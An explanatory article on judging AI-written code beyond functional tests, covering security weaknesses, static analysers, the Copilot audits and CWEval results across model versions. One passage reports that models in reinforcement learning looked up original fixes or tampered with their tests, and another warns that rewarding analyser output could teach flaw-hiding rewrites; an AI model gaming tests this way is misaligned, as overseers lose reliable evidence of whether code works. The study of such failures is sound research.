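# Code qualities that tests and AI judges miss: security, maintainability and readability

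## What tests check and what they leave out

A language model that writes code takes a description of a task, usually in plain English, and produces a program. The people who build, compare and use such models mostly judge the programs by running them. Someone writes a set of functional tests for the task, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the intended behaviour. The program passes if every result matches.

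A program can pass all of its tests and still be easy to attack or hard to change or understand. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and found that most measured only the quality they set out to improve. Measuring more than test results has become more pressing as scores have risen. According to Kadam, the leading system reached 97% in September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks from real software projects. When nearly every model passes, the tests can no longer be used to tell which one writes better code.

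### How a test result becomes a score and a reward

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for today's benchmarks with HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems written by hand at OpenAI. Each problem gives the name and description of a function and comes with an average of 7.7 tests. Researchers had often graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference answer, but many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

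Their score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests. To estimate it they draw n attempts, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. They then average over the problems. If 20 of 200 attempts at a problem pass, pass@1 is 0.10 and pass@10 is about 0.66.

Benchmarks built from real projects work on the same principle. The model receives a bug report and the project's code, and returns a patch (a set of edits). *SWE-Master* (2026) describes two groups of tests that are then run on the patch. "Fail-to-pass" tests reproduce the bug, and "pass-to-pass" tests check that features that already worked still do. The patch counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes.

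Developers also use this verdict to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that earned high rewards. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the reward in about twenty lines of Python. It runs the program's tests and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 if any fails or the run exceeds three seconds. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), most work in the area uses this kind of all-or-nothing reward. Some researchers give partial credit for the fraction of tests passed, which makes the reward more fine-grained but still measures only what the tests check.

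Even for checking whether code works, a benchmark is only as reliable as its tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and pass rates fell by up to 19.3% when models had one attempt at each problem and by up to 28.9% when they had a hundred. Newer benchmarks also have flawed tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some of these tasks have tests so strict that they reject correct code, and others have tests that check too little to catch an incomplete fix.

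Training makes such errors worse, because the model learns to do whatever the tests mistakenly reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models that looked up the original fix or tampered with the tests. After the team added an automated check on task quality and monitored the model's behaviour, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The team argues that tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool but cover "only a thin layer of intent".

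### Security, maintainability and readability

The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC 25010 standard divides software product quality into nine characteristics, including functional suitability, security and maintainability. Functional tests address functional suitability.

Security is a program's ability to protect data and keep working properly when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) write in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* that a functional mistake produces a failed test or a crash, while a security mistake can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. A weakness is a type of coding mistake, and a vulnerability is a weakness in a particular program that an attacker could use. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a numbered catalogue of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

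Maintainability is how easily and safely other people can change the code later. Readability is how easily a person can understand the code by reading it. The two are closely related, and Kadam treats them as one. The software practitioners in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) also tended to associate readability with maintainability, and they regarded working code as only a prerequisite. But a clear ten-line passage pasted into thirty files is easy to read and hard to change. A grader may also judge one quality well and the other badly, so it helps to keep them separate.

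### One function, three versions

Suppose a website stores each user's files in a separate folder and needs a function that returns a file by name. The user's identity comes from the login system, which the site trusts. The file name comes from the web request, so a stranger can put anything in it.

```python
import os
ROOT = "/srv/files"

def read_file(user, name):                      # Version A
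    path = os.path.join(ROOT, user, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

```python
def read_file(user, name):                      # Version B
    folder = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(ROOT, user))
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(folder, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([folder, path]) != folder:
        raise PermissionError(name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
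        return f.read()
```

```python
def read_file(user, name):                      # Version C
    p = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(ROOT, user))
    if name.endswith(".txt"):
        q = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(p, name))
        if not os.path.commonpath([p, q]) != p:
            with open(q, "rb") as x:
                return x.read()
        else:
            raise PermissionError(name)
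    else:
        q2 = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(p, name))
        if os.path.commonpath([q2, p]) == p:
            with open(q2, "rb") as x2:
                return x2.read()
        raise PermissionError(name)
```

A reasonable set of functional tests, run on a folder with a few sample files in it, might look like this:

```python
def test_plain_file():
    assert read_file("ana", "notes.txt") == b"hello"

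def test_file_in_subfolder():
    assert read_file("ana", "2026/report.pdf") == b"%PDF"

def test_missing_file():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        read_file("ana", "nothing.txt")
```

All three versions pass all three tests, so they would get the same score on a benchmark and the same reward in training.

Version A is still dangerous. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so a request on Ana's behalf for `../ben/notes.txt` returns Ben's notes, and `../../../etc/passwd` returns a system file. This mistake is called path traversal, number 22 in the catalogue. MITRE's *CWE-22* also describes an attack that works without dots, because Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder in front of a name that is an absolute path, such as `/etc/passwd`.

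Version B closes both routes. `realpath` follows every pair of dots and every symbolic link (an entry that points somewhere else on the disk) to find where a path leads, and the next line rejects anything outside the user's folder. The order of these steps matters. MITRE gives the example of a program that checks whether a path begins with `/safe_dir/` before resolving it, and so accepts `/safe_dir/../important.dat`.

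The functional tests miss the hole because they use inputs the programmer had in mind, and an attacker deliberately picks others. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because ordinary file names don't contain `../`. Never returning a file from outside the folder is arguably part of what the function should do, so a good tester would have covered it. A test for it is easy to write, but only for someone who already has this weakness in mind.

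Version C is exactly as safe as B. Its trouble begins with the next request. Say the site decides that files whose names start with a dot should stay private. In B a programmer adds one condition. In C the same condition has to go in two places, and a programmer who adds it only to the `.txt` branch leaves the function handing out `.env`, a file in which many projects keep their passwords. No test written today can fail on account of a rule that nobody has requested yet. (A poorly maintainable program can thus turn into an insecure one later, which is one reason not to treat the qualities as unrelated.)

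C is also hard to read. It has a double negative and meaningless names, and a reader has to compare the two branches line by line to see that they do the same thing. No one reads the code when a test runs, so none of this can affect the result.

*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that benchmarks of this sort may lead developers to put function ahead of security when they train models. This is a conjecture about incentives rather than a measurement, but the example shows the mechanism, since training that rewards A, B and C equally does not steer a model toward B. Consistent with this, audits find many weaknesses in generated code, and maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, reject some patches that pass every test.

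### Five other graders

Five kinds of grader can supplement functional tests. They come here in rough order of cost.

A static analyser, such as CodeQL, searches source code for known bad patterns without running it. It takes little enough computation to run on every program, but as Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, some weaknesses do not show up in source code taken in isolation. For example, nothing in Version A shows that `name` comes from a stranger. An analyser that also has the surrounding web code can detect this. An analyser can also wrongly report Version B if it has no rule that recognises B's check as valid.

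A security test runs the program on input crafted to trigger one particular weakness. Here it would request Ben's notes as Ana and fail any version that returned them, which separates A from B and C. The experiments in *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) start from programs that pass all their functional tests, and the security tests that these programs still fail become the targets for repair. Security tests are easy to run, but someone has to choose the weakness and write the attack. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model for both steps. It also keeps a functional test, since code can pass a security test by dropping the feature that the task required.

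A structural metric is a number computed from the shape of the code, and is no harder to obtain than an analyser's report. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which for code this simple is one plus the number of `if` statements. Version A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 4. The metric distinguishes C from B, but it ranks A, the vulnerable version, best because a security check adds a branch and the lowest score is best.

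An AI judge is a language model asked to score code or choose the better of two pieces. In principle, it can comment on both the security hole in A and the confusing code in C in one reading, and it costs much less than a person. But its verdicts may not be reliable. Kadam cites one experiment in which every judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables.

Human experts are the most expensive option, and Kadam calls human evaluation the reference for readability. An expert can also question the set-up, for instance by asking whether the user's identity comes from the login system, as B and C need it to in order to be safe. Different qualities need different experts, however. A security engineer may know little about what will annoy the team that maintains the code. The Qwen Team considers expert review faithful to what people want and hard to fool, but impossible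 to scale to the volume that training needs.

To compare graders, one has to count their mistakes. For a grader that looks for flaws, a true positive is a real flaw that it reports, a false positive is a report about code that is fine, and a false negative is a real flaw that it misses. (The Qwen Team, writing about rewards, use "false positive" for a bad program that passes its tests. The event that counts as positive there is the pass.) Two ratios summarise the counts:

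- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of reports that are right.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real flaws that the grader reports.

If 20 programs in 100 are vulnerable and an analyser reports 15, of which 12 are vulnerable, its precision is 80% (12 of 15) and its recall is 60% (12 of 20). Both figures are needed, since a tool that reports every program has perfect recall. Published figures vary widely. Kadam cites a detector with 96% precision and 79% recall, based on a manual check by its own developers. Kadam also cites a study in which CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java programs, a recall of 22.5%.

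Whether a missed vulnerability or a false alarm matters more depends on how the alarms are used. Siddiq and colleagues argue that a missed vulnerability can do severe damage, while a false alarm requires only some extra review. That is true when a person reads the alarms, but nobody reads them in training, so a false alarm on Version B would push the model away from the code one wants.

Both ratios also require knowing which flaws are real. A working attack can prove that a security flaw is real. No comparable test can show that a function is hard to read, so the best available evidence is the opinion of competent readers, who may disagree. Kadam recommends having people review a sample of the code to validate the cheaper graders, rather than to add another score. If that works, a modest number of expert labels (verdicts from people qualified to judge the quality in question) could make the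 cheaper graders trustworthy. It is still unclear which graders can tell A, B and C apart, and how many expert labels are needed to supply what the other graders miss. The answers may differ for security, maintainability and readability.

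## Auditing generated code for vulnerabilities with prompts and static analysers

In August 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, and found that about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. This is the best-known figure on the security of generated code, and it came mostly from a static analyser, the cheapest of the five graders. Copilot was then a preview product built on OpenAI's Codex models, so the figure is out of date. Newer models write safer code, but all seven model families tested in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) still produce some code that works but is insecure. The 2021 audit is still worth understanding in detail because later researchers reused its method and people often quote its result without its conditions.

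### How the 2021 audit worked

Pearce and colleagues began with MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They left out seven, mainly because CodeQL could not detect them or because they arise from the design of a whole system rather than a few lines of code. For each of the other 18, they prepared three scenarios, which are short, incomplete programs in C or Python. A scenario initially contains no weakness, but an obvious way of completing it would introduce one. About half of the scenarios came from CodeQL's examples and documentation, and the rest came from MITRE's catalogue or the team.

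They then took each scenario through four steps:

1. They placed the cursor at the gap and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions.
2. They inserted each completion into the program and discarded duplicates and anything that would not compile. A script first repaired trivial slips such as a missing brace.
3. They checked each remaining program for the one weakness that its scenario targeted, and ignored all others. CodeQL did the checking for 40 of the 54 scenarios, and the team did it by hand for the other 14.
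4. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. If Copilot assembled a dangerous database command but stopped before the line that would run it, the program counted as safe.

Of 1,084 valid programs, 477 (44%) were vulnerable. The rate was 50% in C and 38% in Python. Copilot's top suggestion, which a hurried user would be most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. Two smaller experiments tested 17 variations on a single database task and 18 scenarios in the hardware language Verilog. Across all three experiments, about 40% of the 1,689 programs from 89 scenarios were vulnerable.

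The average hides large differences between weaknesses, as these results from the main experiment show:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | The program uses memory without checking that it received any | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | A user's input becomes part of an operating-system command | 55 of 66 (83%) |
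| Insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522) | The program stores passwords in a form that is easy to crack | 40 of 61 (66%) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A user's input leads to a file outside the permitted folder | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | A user's input becomes part of a database command | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A user's input becomes part of a web page's code | 12 of 63 (19%) |

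### What counted as vulnerable

One scenario gave Copilot C code that generates three random numbers and asked it to convert them to text. For each number, the first line below was already in the scenario, and Copilot's top suggestion supplied the other two:

```c
float a = (float)rand();
char s1[32];
sprintf(s1, "%f", a);
```

The function `sprintf` writes the number as text into `s1`, a block of memory with room for 32 characters, without checking that the text fits. A number of this type can take up to 47 characters, plus one to mark the end. Any excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of the program. MITRE ranked this weakness, the out-of-bounds write, first on its list.

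But this particular program is harmless. Its numbers come from `rand()`, which returns at most 2,147,483,647 on the Linux system the team used, and printing that with six decimals takes 17 characters. The pattern is bad, and it would be dangerous if the numbers came from somewhere else. Pearce and colleagues said explicitly that they did not consider whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses they found, so in the terms used here, they counted weaknesses and not proven vulnerabilities.

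Another scenario asked for a web page that greets a user by name. One completion put the name straight into the page, which is a cross-site scripting vulnerability because any code in the "name" would run in the visitor's browser. Another passed the name through `escape()`, which turns such code into harmless text. Copilot's top suggestion passed the name to a page template that was not part of the program. The template might or might not have escaped the name, so the team counted this completion as safe.

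In the database experiment, the result depended heavily on the surrounding code. The basic version of the task produced 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. When the same file contained another database function, written safely, none of 18 programs was vulnerable. When the added function was open to SQL injection, 17 of 18 were. A comment asking for code written "in a secure manner" did not help (10 of 25 were vulnerable), although with so few programs the difference could easily be chance.

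### What the 40% figure measures

The 40% figure is best read as how often Copilot made a dangerous mistake when a task offered an obvious opportunity for one. Most programming tasks offer no such opportunity, so the figure does not mean that 40% of everything Copilot wrote was vulnerable. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which Bandit, a static analyser for Python, found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to HumanEval. The tools and the weaknesses differed, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

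Other factors pushed the figure down. The team checked each program for only one weakness, though they noted that many programs had several. They also gave unfinished completions the benefit of the doubt, and CodeQL may have missed some weaknesses. We don't know how far the upward and downward errors cancel out, so there is no simple way to convert the 40% into a rate for ordinary programming.

The team also did not check whether the programs did what the prompt asked. A completion that updated a database record instead of deleting it would count as safe if it avoided SQL injection. This is a serious gap for anyone grading code that passes tests, because they need to know the share of *working* programs that are insecure, which cannot be calculated from the audit's results. Broken programs may have been safer than working ones because they did less, or they may have been less safe.

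The audit also removed duplicates, so the 44% is a share of distinct programs. If Copilot offered the same safe completion ten times and a vulnerable one once, the audit would count one of each. The result for top suggestions is therefore closer to what a user would have experienced.

### Repeating the audit on a newer Copilot

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, reran the Python scenarios on a later version of Copilot. They found 112 of 411 programs vulnerable, or 27%, compared with 38% in the original study. They give the original figure as 36.54% because their table lists one vulnerable program for a scenario in which Pearce and colleagues had found eleven. Between the two studies, GitHub had added a filter against common insecure patterns, including hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and path traversal.

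The grading changed between the two studies, so the drop may not reflect progress. Pearce and colleagues had written their own CodeQL searches for hard-coded passwords and for one of the path traversal scenarios, but these no longer ran on the newer CodeQL, so the replication used different ones. For password storage, Pearce and colleagues had counted outdated methods of scrambling passwords as a weakness, while the replication deliberately ignored the strength of the method. These changes affect seven of the 29 scenarios. Excluding those seven, the rate is 34% in the original (149 of 438) and 35% in the replication (109 of 312).

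Even so, the newer Copilot was probably somewhat safer, though the size of the improvement depends on how the rates are averaged. The replication collected from 1 to 32 programs per scenario, and a few large scenarios with high rates dominate its total. If each of the 22 unaffected scenarios counts equally, the average rate falls from 36% to 27%. A comparison of two models with a static analyser should use the same analyser version, searches and mix of tasks for both.

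### Copilot code in real projects

Scenarios written to invite mistakes are weak evidence about the code that people keep. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for such code by looking for projects and comments that credited an AI tool. They collected 733 pieces of Python and JavaScript, 672 from Copilot and the rest from two similar tools. They scanned each piece for every kind of weakness, using CodeQL and a second analyser made for the language, and removed false positives by hand.

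Of the 733 pieces, 200 (27.3%) had weaknesses, with rates of 30% for Python and 24% for JavaScript. The near match with the replication's 27% is a coincidence. Most of the pieces were whole files, with a median length of 74 lines, and a longer file has more room for a weakness. Developers had also chosen to keep this code. The sample includes only code from developers who said they had used an AI tool, and most of their projects were small and little known.

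The 628 weaknesses in those files vary in importance. The most common, at 18%, was the use of random numbers that an attacker could predict. This is serious in a function that creates password-reset links but irrelevant in a game that shuffles cards, and games made up 16% of the Python files. Seven of the weaknesses were dead code (code that never runs), which affects maintainability more than security. The study is good evidence that analysers raise real warnings about a sizeable share of published AI-written code, but it does not show how many of those programs someone could attack.

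### Would people have done better?

These rates don't show whether Copilot was worse than the programmers it was helping. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) examined 153 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in 33.3% of cases and wrote the eventual fix in 25.5%. In the remaining 41.2%, it wrote other code, which the researchers did not assess for safety.

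"Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?" concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. The design cannot support this, because it tested Copilot only where a human had already introduced a vulnerability, which makes the human failure rate 100%. Suppose two equally careful programmers each make a mistake in 30% of difficult spots, independently. If we look only at the spots where the first one failed, the second will fail in 30% of them and seem far better. A fair test would also include places where the human wrote safe code, and count how often Copilot introduced a flaw there. The study does show that Copilot often repeated known mistakes, more often for some weaknesses than for others.

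*Lost at C* avoids the selection problem with a randomised experiment. Fifty-eight students wrote functions for a shopping list in C over two weeks, half of them with suggestions from a Codex model. Three of the researchers read all the code together without knowing which group it came from. They tested whether the assisted group's rate of security bugs was at most 10% higher than the control group's, a limit they had set in advance. The assisted group's rate of severe bugs stayed within that limit. Among the assisted students, 63% of the bugs were in code they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

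One student accepted a suggestion that passed the basic functional tests but contained three weaknesses. The worst was another use of `sprintf` to write to a fixed-size buffer. This flaw was harmless in the random-number program but dangerous here, because the text included an item name that the user could make as long as they liked.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) had 25 participants, mostly graduate students, solve one problem with Copilot and another without it. The average security score was 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without, where 100 means that none of the listed weaknesses was present. Of the 17 people who produced working solutions to both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without. Copilot seemed to help on the harder problem, but the groups were small.

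Neither experiment found a large effect in either direction. Both studied mostly students working in C, and the second could have missed a moderate difference. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. The evidence from this period therefore does not settle whether assistance made code less secure, though it suggests that unassisted programmers made many of the same mistakes, which cannot be seen from the 40% figure alone.

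### How a static analyser finds a flaw

Both user studies had people search for the vulnerabilities because the researchers had tried CodeQL and found it unreliable for their purpose.

CodeQL first converts the source code into a database that describes the program's structure, such as which functions call which others and where each value goes. It then runs queries over this database, each describing a bad pattern. The standard collection of security and quality queries for Python that Fu and colleagues used makes 168 security checks.

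A query for path traversal, for example, needs a list of sources (places where outside data enters the program), a list of sinks (operations that are dangerous if they receive such data), and a list of checks that make the data safe. It reports every route from a source to a sink that does not pass through one of those checks. Suppose that the file-reading function from the previous section, in its unsafe Version A, is part of a website with this code:

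```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    return read_file(current_user(), request.args["name"])
```

Here `request.args` is a source, because it holds whatever the visitor typed into the address. The value becomes the argument `name`, then part of `path`, and then reaches `open`, which is a sink. Nothing checks the value along the way, so CodeQL can report the route without running the program or needing an attack input. It can also examine parts of the program that a test would never reach.

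The same design explains most of the misses, because CodeQL can only find patterns that someone has described in a query. If a value passes through a library that the query doesn't cover, or through a function whose code is missing, CodeQL may fail to trace it and miss the flaw. This is a particular problem for generated code, which is often only a fragment.

Some flaws depend on facts that are hard to work out from the source. Pearce and colleagues found that CodeQL had limited ability to determine the size of a block of memory, which is needed to judge a call to `sprintf`. Other flaws depend on what the program is for. A website should refuse dangerous uploads, for example, but whether a file type is dangerous depends on what the site does with it, which the source code may not show. Pearce and colleagues checked those scenarios by hand.

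### How much static analysers miss

SecurityEval is a set of 130 Python tasks that each target one weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that its developers examined code Copilot had written for these tasks and found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples (24) with CodeQL and 73.84% (96) by manual inspection. If the manual verdicts are right, CodeQL found at most 25% of the vulnerable samples.

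Asare, Asokan and Nagappan got even worse results in 2024, when CodeQL missed every vulnerability in their sample solutions during preliminary trials. They suspected a faulty installation, so they ran it on examples from CodeQL's own collection, and it found the flaws. About half the scenarios in the 2021 audit came from that same collection, so CodeQL's recall may have been unusually good in that audit, and researchers should not expect the same on other code.

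Other analysers do better on some code. The detector that Kadam cites, with 96% precision and 79% recall, comes from CyberSecEval, another security benchmark. But its developers measured its accuracy on their own benchmark, which uses the weaknesses and languages that the detector was built to cover. The difference between 25% and 79% therefore reflects the choice of code as much as the quality of the two tools.

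Recall makes a large difference to how one should read an audit. The number of real flaws that an analyser reports equals its reports multiplied by its precision, and dividing by recall gives the number of flaws in total, so

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

If an analyser with 96% precision and 79% recall flags 20% of programs as vulnerable, the true rate is about 24%. If it has perfect precision but only 25% recall, and flags the same 20%, the true rate is 80%. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked a sample of similar code by hand, including code the analyser did not flag. Fu and colleagues checked only the warnings, which improves precision but leaves recall unknown.

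Sandoval and colleagues rejected CodeQL because it raised too many false alarms and missed too many vulnerabilities for their purposes. They audited the code by hand instead, which took 66 person-hours for 58 student programs and five written entirely by the model, or more than an hour per program.

Static analysers are still useful for pointing to specific lines to repair. Fu and colleagues gave flawed code back to Copilot's chat assistant, which by then ran on the newer GPT-4 model. The standard "fix" command removed 19.3% of the weaknesses, and including the analysers' warning messages in the request raised the figure to 55.5%. However, they judged the repairs with the same analysers, so a rewrite that kept a flaw in a form the analysers didn't detect would have counted as a success. Training a model to satisfy an analyser could reward the same kind of rewrite.

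## Testing function and security on the same program

A grader has to run functional and security tests on the same program, because broken code can still score well on security. If `read_file` refused every request, no attacker could use it to get Ben's notes and CodeQL would have nothing to report, but Ana couldn't read her own files either.

The Copilot audits did not test function and security on the same program, and later research on safer code generation often measured the two on separate sets of tasks. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated three methods from that research. One of them, SafeCoder, trains a model further on 465 security examples covering 23 weaknesses, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its developers measured security with CodeQL and tested function on other tasks, including HumanEval.

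Under SafeCoder's own procedure, CodeQL rated 89.0% of the code secure. The model was a SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B, which is small and now old. The team then gave it 67 Python tasks that each come with tests of both function and security, and made ten attempts at each. CodeQL rated 64.8% of these attempts secure, but only 3.0% passed the tests:

| Outcome | Share of the 670 attempts |
|---|---|
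| The model produced no code | 26.6% |
| The code could not run | 37.0% |
| The code ran but failed a functional or security test | 33.4% |
| The code passed the tests of both function and security | 3.0% |

CodeQL never runs the code, so a program that would crash immediately can still count as secure. The third row combines vulnerable code with code that does the wrong thing, so it doesn't show how much of SafeCoder's *working* code was unsafe. The paper also reports that 10.2% of attempts both passed the tests and satisfied CodeQL, Bandit and an AI judge, which is impossible if only 3.0% passed the tests. At least one of these figures is wrong, though both are far below 64.8%.

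Another of the three methods, PromSec, rewrites a program repeatedly until an analyser stops finding weaknesses. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure, but 60.0% of the output could not run and only 13.3% passed the tests. Tessa and colleagues suspect that PromSec often removed weaknesses by deleting or oversimplifying the code around them.

### How CWEval scores a program

CWEval, a benchmark from 2025, has two sets of tests for every task, one for function and one for security. Its 119 tasks cover 31 weaknesses in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each task, the model receives a partial file with the function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. Security matters in each operation, such as unpacking an archive, but the comment does not mention it.

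Each task also comes with two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that also passes the security tests. For the file-reading function, these could be Versions A and B. Running the tests on both confirms that the security test can detect the flaw and that the functional tests don't reject the safe version.

Santos de Moura and colleagues give four measures for these results. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task, of which p pass the functional tests and b pass both sets. Then

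func@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

func-sec@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

functionality-security gap = func@k − func-sec@k

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

The first formula is the pass@k score used with HumanEval. The second is the same, except that an attempt must also be secure to count as a success. In the conditional vulnerability rate, p and b are totals over a group of tasks, such as all the tasks for one weakness.

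For example, suppose that 90 of 100 attempts at a task pass the functional tests and 60 of those also pass the security tests. For k = 1, func@1 is 0.90 and func-sec@1 is 0.60. The gap is 0.30, which means that 30% of all attempts worked but were insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is 30/90, which means that a third of the programs a developer would have accepted after running the functional tests were insecure.

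With fifty attempts (k = 50), the gap on this task is zero. Only 40 of the 100 attempts fail at least one set of tests, so any 50 include at least ten that pass both. A large gap at k = 50 means that on some tasks the model writes code that works but is rarely, if ever, safe. A developer with fifty programs still needs a way to find a safe one. For someone who accepts the first program that works, k = 1 is more relevant.

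The gap also depends on how capable the model is. Suppose a weaker model passes the functional tests in 45 of 100 attempts and also passes the security tests in 30 of those 45. Its gap is 0.15, half that of the first model, but a third of its working programs are still insecure. The gap is therefore best reported alongside the conditional rate. At k = 1, dividing the gap by func@1 gives the conditional rate for the whole benchmark.

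### Tracking 32 models over two and a half years

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a study of how the gap changes from one model version to the next. It covers 32 models from seven families, released between February 2024 and August 2026. Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary, and the other five families are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The study includes three successive versions from each family, with the smaller, cheaper models where they existed. Each model attempted each of CWEval's 119 tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total.

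In every family, the newest flagship model wrote more code that was both functional and secure than the oldest one did. None closed the gap. At k = 1, the newest flagships' gaps range from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This table shows how much each family's gap changed:

| Family | Oldest and newest flagship | Months between them | Change in gap at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −0.175 |
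| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | −0.094 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | 5 | −0.056 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | −0.050 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 11 | −0.046 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | −0.037 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −0.027 (not statistically significant) |

The gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 can hide an improvement in security. In Google's result, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94 and func-sec@1 rose from roughly 0.38 to 0.66, so the gap barely changed. But the share of working code that was insecure fell from about 44% to 30%, which is a benefit to anyone who uses only code that works.

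Newer versions are not always more secure. GPT-5 had a gap of about 0.10, slightly narrower than its successor GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest rates. Cheaper models were sometimes worse than flagships and often about the same. Of 22 comparisons, nine showed a statistically significant difference, and the cheaper model had the wider gap in eight of those.

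### Which flaws remain and which return

Nearly all models failed on two weaknesses. In log injection (CWE-117), a program copies outside text into its log without removing line breaks. A typical Python answer builds the log entry like this:

```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If `msg` contains a line break followed by text in the same format, the log will show a second entry for something that never happened. In HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), line breaks get into the headers that a website sends to a browser, which lets an attacker add headers or replace the page. Removing line breaks from the input prevents both flaws, so the models could surely write the fix. GPT-5 included it in more than half of its working programs for response splitting, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of this improvement.

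Some flaws appeared only in code from newer models. On one task, earlier models searched for the user's text literally, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a regular expression, a type of search pattern. Some regular expressions take an extremely long time to match, so an attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can freeze the program. The newer code is less safe, probably because it does more.

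C code from OpenAI's newest models also sometimes reads past the end of a block of memory, which GPT-4o's code never did in these tasks. Path traversal, the flaw in Version A, still affects at least half of the working code from each of the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The programming language and its libraries also affect security. When the task was to check a signed login token, 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The insecure programs let the token's sender choose the signing algorithm. The Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm, so almost every model did. But in a task that loads YAML data, 80% of working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of those in JavaScript. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which most models then used, while the JavaScript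 loader is safe by default.

There are two main reasons for caution about these results. CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, so a large change may come from a single function. It is also older than most of the models, and some of them may have been trained on its tasks. That training could exaggerate the improvement over time, but it would not explain why models still fail on log injection or why old flaws came back.

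### Did models get smarter but not safer?

An earlier study using the same benchmark was more pessimistic. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten attempts at each task and 14,280 programs in total. Among the newest versions, the gap at k = 10 was 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. The team described the progress of the two proprietary families as marginal and found no significant progress for Llama.

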